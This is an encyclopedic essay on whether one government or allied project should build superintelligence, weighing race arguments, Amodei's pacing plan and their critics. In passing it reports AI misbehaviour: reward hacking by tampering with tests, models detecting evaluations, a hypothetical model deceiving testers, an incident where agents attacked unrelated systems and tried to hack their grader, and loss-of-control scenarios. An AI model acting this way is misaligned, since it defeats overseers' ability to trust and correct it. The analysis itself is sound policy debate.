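# Whether a single national or allied project should lead the development of superintelligence

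## What is being proposed, and the terms of the debate

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta in the United States and Alibaba in China among the companies that openly aim to build it. Since 2024, some analysts, company leaders and officials have argued that the United States and its democratic allies must build it before China or any other rival does. Some of them also want to combine the work into a single project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Critics reply that a race could start a war or produce a superintelligence that nobody controls. Others accept the race but think a single project would put far too much power in a few hands.

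### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. An AGI could take over an accountant's job and then a programmer's without being redesigned. Writers differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so two people who both want to reach it first may have quite different systems in mind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) requires human performance or better on all or almost all of them. The American commission that proposed a national AGI programme in 2024 set a higher standard still. Its definition includes systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news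 outlet on government technology.

Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for superintelligence. They describe a system that, on virtually any problem, would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on that problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplays every human at the board game Go, does not qualify because it can only play Go.

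An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate it with an AI researcher that a laboratory copies 10,000 times. The copies develop a better AI researcher, which the laboratory then copies too. It is unclear how fast this loop would run. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage each year. If every improvement in AI also raises the rate of improvement, growth becomes hyperbolic and mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time. No physical process does this, and Genewein and colleagues note that natural limits usually bend such curves into an S long before then, though nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI.

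Compute means the computer chips, and the processing they supply, used to train and run AI models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that a national project investing $244 billion a year for three years could manage about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day run. That is several thousand times as many as GPT-4 took, and would come about two years earlier than on the existing trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplied together, these gains give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". They warn that each factor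 is uncertain and that the errors compound.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals a copy has the model without paying for the enormous training run that produced it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that urges the government to secure AI research, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Some developers publish their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts these open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Theft and publication can therefore shrink a country's lead, meaning the calendar time by which its best AI systems are ahead of another country's, even if the rival has done none of the research.

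Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose a company rewards a coding assistant whenever its program passes a set of tests. The assistant may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that capable systems often find unintended ways like this to earn a reward. They add that trainers can reward a system for what it does but largely do not know why it does it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Alignment matters to the race because a country that built superintelligence first but could not align it would gain very little.

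Most of the argument depends on the last term, decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state might gain such a lead if its AI could locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, and so remove the threat of retaliation. Some analysts fear this outcome, while others expect countermeasures to prevent it.

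### Two questions that people run together

The phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests that democracies should develop superintelligence first and that there should be a single project, but someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, joins them. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects the American government to start an AGI project once scientists and officials agree that superintelligence is close, which is at least as much a forecast as a recommendation. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, answers yes only to the first question. Its *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, but the company wants to protect a lead that competing companies have built. An article in Lawfare, a publication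 on law and national security, argues more bluntly for American leadership across many uses of AI and against a secretive, centralised AGI project, on the ground that democracy depends on the diffusion of power.

Other writers reject the aim of being first. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety before speed and avoid provoking a race. A laboratory that included China as a full member would be a single project, but it would not make any one country the winner.

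| | One project | Several projects, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies should be first | Aschenbrenner: an American government project | Anthropic and the Lawfare article: a democratic lead without a merger |
| Being first should not be the aim | An international laboratory that includes China | Rendall and colleagues: safety measures and cooperation; others: a halt |

Even Michael Kuiken, the commission member who did most to explain its proposal, left the second question open. He told Axios (2025) that the United States had to be the first mover and that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies", a phrase that could cover one contractor or several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes the general point that a government that wants to be heavily involved in AGI can use defence contracts and public-private partnerships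 without centralising development.

The two questions affect each other. For instance, pooling all Western chips might lengthen the lead over China, or it might prompt China to pool its own. Forethought's researchers found the net effect unclear, which is a good reason not to treat a yes to one question as a yes to the other.

### The five main options

Most proposals are versions of one of these.

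1. One government project. The United States would bring its leading researchers and much of its compute into one organisation, and nobody else in the country would train models of the same rank. The government might run it directly or through a contractor. Either way, no domestic competitor would remain.

2. A merged allied project. The United States and other democracies would pool chips, money and staff. Forethought describes a restrained version in which the central body only trains and safety-tests the underlying models, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access.

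3. Several private companies in a coalition that protects its lead. The companies go on competing while allied governments guard model weights and limit the sale of advanced chips to rivals. Compute is the critical bottleneck on this view, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports the projection behind it: Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, would reach only four per cent of the total compute capacity of its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026.

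4. An international project. Many states would fund and govern one effort together, with or without China. The usual name is a "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run jointly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang class it with the Manhattan-style plan as a strategy of monopoly, since both would put a single body in charge of the most advanced AI.

5. An agreed halt. States would stop short of superintelligence, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Campaigners have hardened on this: *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records that the "Statement on Superintelligence" of late 2025 sought a prohibition, where the organisation behind it had earlier sought a pause.

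Which of these options someone favours depends heavily on what they expect superintelligence to do. Amadori and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of these expectations from experts' public statements. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first country with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence and probably does not survive, or survives without power. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the military balance or ending civilisation.

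Adherents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they disagree about whether the people who build superintelligence will be able to control it. A person who changed their mind on that one point could move from wanting to win the race to wanting to stop it. Someone who holds the replacement view has less reason to do either because, on that view, a lead of some months would bring commercial and scientific advantages that a rival could later match. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge between the doctrines, so most real positions are less clear-cut.

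### Where the debate came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate much of its vocabulary in *Superintelligence* (2014), which examines how an intelligence explosion could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. People in the Silicon Valley AI scene then discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*, before Aschenbrenner took the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. Aschenbrenner drew on the history of the atomic bomb, when colleagues first mocked the physicist Leo Szilard's appeals for secrecy and the government acted only after experimental results had persuaded most scientists. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the related argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should secure a lead in AI and try to make it last. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China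 Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

### AI in December 2026

In December 2026 the best AI systems outdo human experts at some kinds of work, but superintelligence in the sense above does not exist. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also report that AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs, moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. AI agents also do so much of the engineering inside AI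 companies that Rendall and colleagues think an intelligence explosion may arguably be in its early stages. A few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived, while Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Safety methods have not kept pace. Casper and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone make a biological weapon, and that some models can tell when they are being tested, which makes the test results harder to trust.

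### The kinds of evidence

Because superintelligence does not exist, all the evidence about who should build it is indirect. Expert forecasts are the weakest kind. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since dropped so quickly that many now expect AGI within a decade. Genewein and colleagues explain why better forecasts are hard to get. AI speeds up research, but each further advance in a field tends to take more effort than the last. Long-run progress depends on the difference between those two rates, which is very hard to measure early on.

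Game-theory models can show that racing, or skimping on safety, follows from certain assumptions about what the players want and know, but they cannot show whether real governments fit those assumptions. The Manhattan Project and the nuclear rivalry after it involved real, frightened governments, so they are good evidence of how states behave when they think a rival may get a decisive weapon. However, they are a single case, and an atomic bomb, unlike a superintelligence, cannot design its successor. Crisis exercises, in which officials and experts act out a scenario, can reveal options and misunderstandings that nobody had anticipated. But the participants know the consequences are not real, so they may take risks that they would refuse in office.

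The most reliable numbers describe the present. Chip counts and the test scores of American and Chinese models can establish, within a margin of error, who is ahead today and by how many months. They are much weaker evidence of whether the lead will last, and no evidence of whether a lead of that size would be decisive. Claims about intentions can be checked against what governments and companies have done. For example, the case for racing usually assumes that China is racing too, but Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race.

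## The argument that democracies should build superintelligence first

The argument for a democratic lead has five premises. Its supporters rarely set them out in order, and some hold weaker versions than others.

1. Superintelligence is coming soon.
2. Whoever has it first will gain great power over everyone else.
3. Autocracies would use that power worse than democracies would.
4. Democracies can keep their present lead.
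5. Whoever builds superintelligence first can control it.

Therefore, democracies should lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add the assumption that some rival is already racing or is likely to start. They also distinguish a selfish version of the argument from a moral one. In the selfish version, a country should build superintelligence first because any opponent that had it would threaten its security. This version doesn't need premise 3, but it applies equally to China and the United States. Only the moral version gives someone in Kenya or Brazil a reason to want the democracies to win, and it depends heavily on premise 3.

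### Who holds each premise

Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that an intelligence explosion would soon follow. Four months later, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026. Anthropic's statement on the Paris AI summit forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", or AI equivalent to a new state full of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Its May 2026 paper, *2028*, forecasts such systems by 2028. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, challenges the idea that the next two years will settle the competition, and points out that Amodei had published a version of the paper's two scenarios in January 2025. The forecast dates have slipped a little, but AI has advanced so much since 2024 that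 premise 1 looks stronger now than it did then, at least for AGI. A country of geniuses would fall well short of superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it.

Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim on premise 2. He thinks superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons, and that those who had it would completely dominate those who did not. Anthropic makes a weaker claim. It describes a continuing contest, rather than a race with a finish line, on four fronts: the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad, and political stability while economies adjust. Its main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find flaws in software and chain them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had a serious but not decisive advantage, because it could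 have used the model against American infrastructure before anyone in the United States had an equivalent.

Everyone who makes this argument accepts premise 3. Aschenbrenner writes that the survival of the free world is at stake, and Anthropic expects AI to make repression cheaper and more thorough.

Anthropic has done the most to defend premise 4. It argues that Chinese laboratories have plenty of talent but too few chips. It says they stay close to American laboratories by obtaining American chips through smugglers, by renting them in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies cut off this access to chips and stop distillation, they may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Aschenbrenner worried more about theft, and expected China to steal the results of American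 research unless American laboratories became far more secure.

Premise 5 gets the least argument. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can probably solve alignment but that things could easily go wrong during a fast intelligence explosion. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risk very small.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. The remaining autocracies would become increasingly isolated until they were better off accepting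 the same offer than competing.

Amodei hoped democracies would gain a lasting lead, an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States and its allies without an equal rival, and many people expected liberal democracy to spread everywhere. Corr argues in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* that the G7 and NATO should set up a joint task force and put the strategy into effect within months.

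The strategy depends on the autocracies accepting permanent inferiority. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the "eternal 1991" as a clear reason for China and Russia to fear an American project. The offer to share benefits may not reassure them much, since a coalition with overwhelming military power could withdraw it at any time. By 2026 Anthropic was describing the aim more modestly, as leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade, but it still expected the lead to reinforce itself. In the company's favourable scenario for 2028, a stronger lead attracts more partners, who strengthen it further.

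### A lead as time for safety

Some people who worry about losing control of AI also want a democratic lead, because they think a developer with a rival close behind will skimp on safety. Suppose the leading country is 18 months ahead when its newest model starts deceiving the people who test it. The country can stop for a year, find out what went wrong and resume still six months ahead. With a lead of only two months, it would have to carry on or be overtaken. Aschenbrenner similarly compared a two-year lead with a two-month one, and expected a country with the shorter lead to rush through its own intelligence explosion.

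Anthropic adds that in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that China would be less careful if it led. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government institute found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for similar American models. This is good evidence that Chinese developers do less to prevent misuse, but weaker evidence about alignment, since a model can refuse every malicious request and still pursue goals that its developers never intended.

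A longer lead over China would also not stop American companies from racing one another. Amodei himself says commercial competition makes the dangers worse. A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor is just as tempted to hurry whether China is three or thirty months behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why the ability to slow down matters so much. The model compares the level of capability a developer can handle safely, which safety research raises, with the level it has reached, which ordinary AI research raises. Development stays safe as long as the level reached is below the safe level. When it is about to pass the safe level, the developer has to stop, and a test that warns of the danger is nearly useless to a developer that would be overtaken if it stopped. A developer with a lead can stop for a while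 without being overtaken, but the pause shortens the lead, so a country that uses all of an 18-month lead for alignment has no advantage left over its rival at the end.

Getting the lead may also do damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level. Supporters of speed reply that alignment research needs advanced models, because findings about weak systems often don't carry over to strong ones. They add that strong systems can do some of the research themselves, as OpenAI once planned with an automated alignment researcher. If so, slowing AI research would also slow safety research. Both sides could be right at different times, if early systems offer little worth studying and later ones are replaced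 before researchers can study them properly.

### Slowing down without falling behind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the models for alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By September 2026 he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because of what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

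The plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Training and technical progress would continue throughout.

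Amodei writes that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that companies in democracies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If the companies slowed by more than their lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those projects escaped the risks, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

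A country nine months ahead can delay by up to nine months without falling behind, so anything that lengthens its lead allows more time for safety work. This is how Amodei can ask, in the same essay, for a slowdown and for a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on distillation and tighter security at AI companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, and repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

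Whether this works depends largely on whether the American lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it is far too short, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research at once and negotiate with China. He would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei agree that America should not let a determined China win, but they disagree about how much time alignment needs and how hard to try for a deal first.

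Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more hopeful about how long the US can slow down, because he thinks its real advantage is having about nine times China's compute. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could slow down and then speed up again faster than its rival. This would be a good reply to Lifland if alignment took two years, but not if it took ten.

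Another difficulty is that the plan's third step needs the cooperation of the country that the other measures are meant to hold back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that a slowdown will eventually need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead, but it gives little evidence for this. A weaker party may well bargain because it has no better option, but it may also refuse any agreement that would keep it weaker.

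### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic, which makes much of this argument, also stands to profit from it. Limits on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, a point Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made about open-source models in the report by Stan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public based on a claimed $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that competition is pushing companies towards the worst outcomes, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere but adds that a slower pace would also help the leading laboratories strategically.

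A commercial motive is a reason to want independent support for the claims that favour Anthropic, such as the claim that distillation threatens national security. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern. But the motive does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei's plan would put inspectors inside Anthropic as well. The main premises do not depend on Anthropic's word, since Aschenbrenner, several American officials and some of the company's competitors have also defended them.

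### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI would be bad even for the likely winner. They define racing as a national AI policy that aims above all to reach AGI before others. A country with such a policy avoids anything that would slow it down and tries to slow its rivals. They begin by accepting the racers' assumptions, including that AGI would give a decisive strategic advantage, and then assess the harms of racing.

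They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AI could seize power. A person or group could use well-aligned AI to dominate everyone else. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller disruptions could wear societies down until they collapsed. Competitive pressure could also lead people to hand over one task after another to obedient AI systems until humans no longer controlled anything important. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build and need some openness, and a race leaves little time or openness.

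Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum score each outcome and revise the scores as their argument proceeds, to show how these considerations change the decision. Only the order of the scores matters. The two countries are in the same position, and the table shows the scores for one of them.

| Outcome for this country | On the racing view | After counting the risks | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
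| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racing view, a country should race whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, racing scores 4 and restraint scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and restraint scores 0. Both countries therefore race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had held back. Counting the risks lowers the score when both race, but each country still has the same reason to race. The last revision cuts the score for racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because of doubts that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another.

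Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, they are right. But a country still never scores worse by racing, and it scores better by racing if its rival races, so the scores alone do not establish that racing is a mistake.

They also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If the United States races, China has more reason to think it must race too. If the United States holds back, China may do the same, and the United States could also influence it in other ways, such as through deterrence or an agreement with inspections and penalties. They cite a 2025 finding by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was pursuing an AGI race. If he is right, the United States could cause China to race by racing itself. They decline to say what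 a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would keep going, because AI is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce a halt. Anthropic adds that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. That spending could reflect a race to AGI or ordinary industrial policy. The point about enforcement is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement, and that penalties would have to be very strong if AGI would really let a state dominate others.

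Part of their criticism also does not apply to Amodei's current position. A country that slowed its own AI research whenever its lead allowed would not be racing in their sense, even while it restricted its rival's access to chips. The worry about provoking that rival would remain.

### Why the reasons for a race also count against it

Katzke and Futerman try to refute the argument using its own assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They say nobody would have a strong reason to race without these assumptions, but that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous.

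The first danger is war, since a nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before the project was finished. The second is loss of control. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see what was coming and could copy, steal or sabotage it, so a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage only through a very sudden jump in capability, such as an intelligence explosion. Control is hardest during such a jump, because methods that worked on last month's system may fail on this month's and researchers have no time to invent new ones. The damage would also be greatest then, since a system able to defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the United States. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely humans are to lose control, but they argue that anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage should think loss of control more likely and more serious.

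The third danger is to democracy itself. Whoever controlled the system would gain the same overwhelming power over fellow citizens as over foreign enemies.

They admit that a state could accept these dangers and still race rationally. Suppose American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it. Suppose they also regard Chinese domination as no better than losing control. Building is then the safer choice, with a 10% chance of disaster rather than 20%. Holding back becomes safer if an agreement can bring the chance of China building it below 10%. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely China is to go ahead, which the United States can influence.

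This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too, but will race if it isn't. Unlike Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they treat winning the race alone as much worse than mutual restraint, because a lone racer may still provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. The two countries therefore need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because companies now sell their most advanced models to the public and use AI to help build the next ones. Inspectors would have to find the forbidden research inside ordinary commercial laboratories.

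Defenders of a democratic lead can also give up the strong form of premise 2. Anthropic's argument does not require a sudden jump or total dominance, only the view that an authoritarian state with better AI would do harm. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that gradual military and industrial advantages may look like even more reason to compete. This avoids the trap, but if the advantages come gradually, a country can recover from falling behind for a time, and it becomes much harder to justify risking human survival to avoid that setback.

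### Whether the winner would control what it built

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of AI, disputes premise 5. In *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay responding to Amodei's coalition strategy, he argues that the world is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either builds it. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. He proposes that developers build controllable AI tools instead and hold back from AGI until somebody can show that it is safe.

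Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would remain a weapon under the state's control. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei also writes that China's projects might lose control of their AI or, if they don't, use it to dominate the democracies. But Bauschard is right that an AI powerful enough to overcome factories, alliances and nuclear weapons might also overcome its owners, and Amodei says little about why it would not.

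Amodei answers in Part 2 that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On this view, who is first matters a lot because some developers are more careful than others.

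The strength of this reply depends on the odds of keeping control. If a careful democratic project had a 90% chance and a rival had 70%, having the careful project in front would matter a great deal. If the figures were 5% and 3%, being first would be worth almost nothing, and any delay that improved the odds would be worth far more. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate these numbers. Racing would probably lower them for everyone, so supporters of a democratic lead have to show that having the more careful developer ahead outweighs the care that everyone loses by hurrying. Amodei's turn towards a slower pace suggests that he sees this problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the related problem that an intelligence explosion may be the only way to gain an overwhelming lead and would also be the most likely way to lose control.

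### Whether democracies would be better stewards

The best evidence for premise 3 is what China's government already does. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress ethnic minorities. It argues that authoritarian rule has always been limited by its need for large numbers of people to watch, arrest and guard everybody else, because those people can refuse. AI could remove that limit by doing their work. In a democracy, elections, courts and a free press give citizens ways to resist such a system that Chinese citizens lack. Katzke and Futerman oppose a race, but they agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remained democratic.

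*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government's cruelty at home does not prove it will be aggressive abroad. It directs this objection at Amodei, who had conceded that the Chinese people were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. Anthropic can answer that Beijing already hacks foreign governments and exports surveillance technology to other autocrats. It can also answer that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have much less reason for restraint than it has today. This second answer is good, but it applies to any state, and Shultz contends that the United States is the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance.

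The objection from democratic decline is harder to meet. Premise 3 compares today's democracies with today's autocracies, but it should compare the governments that would exist after one of them had superintelligence. Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies here too. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would also need soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and AI could replace them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a coup would become far more likely because the few people controlling the system, whether at a company, leading the project or in the national security establishment, would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Only goodwill would keep those people from misusing it. Katzke and Futerman suggest building a system that puts constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal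 order, but they doubt that anyone would manage this during a secret and hurried race.

Amodei shares some of this fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies" him, and that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his answer that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule is sensible, but it relies on the government that holds the new power to follow it. Premise 3 is therefore much more convincing as a claim about a democracy with working courts, an alert legislature and several competing AI developers than as a claim about any country that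 currently holds elections.

People outside the coalition object that they would bear the consequences of superintelligence without having voted for anyone who decided how to build it. India, Indonesia and Brazil are large democracies, but none belongs to the G7 or NATO, through which Corr wants the coalition to act. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a United Nations General Assembly process on verifying advanced AI, in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would play a central role in setting standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

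Supporters of the coalition could object that this would be slow and give a voice to the autocracies they are trying to outpace. They could also point to Amodei's promise to share the benefits widely. But the countries that accepted his offer would receive medicines and economic growth in exchange for backing the coalition's strategy, with no guaranteed say in how it used its military superiority. A democracy's claim to be a good steward rests on its accountability to the people it governs, and most of the people affected would live outside the coalition's countries.

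## Whether being first would give a decisive advantage

The argument for racing is much weaker if the country that comes second can soon catch up. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one that would let a project "achieve complete world domination". A country whose AI is slightly better than anyone else's is a long way from that. It would have to get through four steps:

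1. Its AI speeds up AI research, and its rivals cannot copy the results quickly enough to keep up.
2. The improved AI makes discoveries about weapons and manufacturing that would have taken human researchers decades.
3. The country turns those discoveries into working equipment, in large numbers, before its rivals find an answer.
4. The equipment can destroy a rival's nuclear weapons or stop them from arriving.

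A country that managed only the first three would still be extremely powerful. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "subnuclear dominance", meaning that a state could subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. They reserve "strategic monopoly" for the case where a state overturns the nuclear balance and has its rivals at its mercy. Aschenbrenner predicts a strategic monopoly. Anthropic's case for a democratic lead requires only subnuclear dominance, or something weaker.

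### How far ahead the leader would be

Bostrom's original reasoning compares the length of the takeoff, the time the leading project needs to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, with the gap between that project and the next. If the takeoff lasts a few weeks and the gap is six months, the leader has superintelligence before the next project begins its takeoff. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. In the earlier technology races Bostrom examined, such as those for satellites and long-range missiles, the second country usually succeeded a few months to a few years after the first. With gaps of that size, on this reasoning, the outcome depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff.

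Believers in the dominance doctrine expect an intelligence explosion to be fast. They think it could overcome even a shortage of chips or electricity, as Amadori and colleagues explain, because AI could help design and produce faster, more efficient chips. Any gap between the leader and its rivals would then grow at an increasing rate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give a more modest illustration, in which automated research speeds up progress tenfold and fits a decade of AI development into one year.

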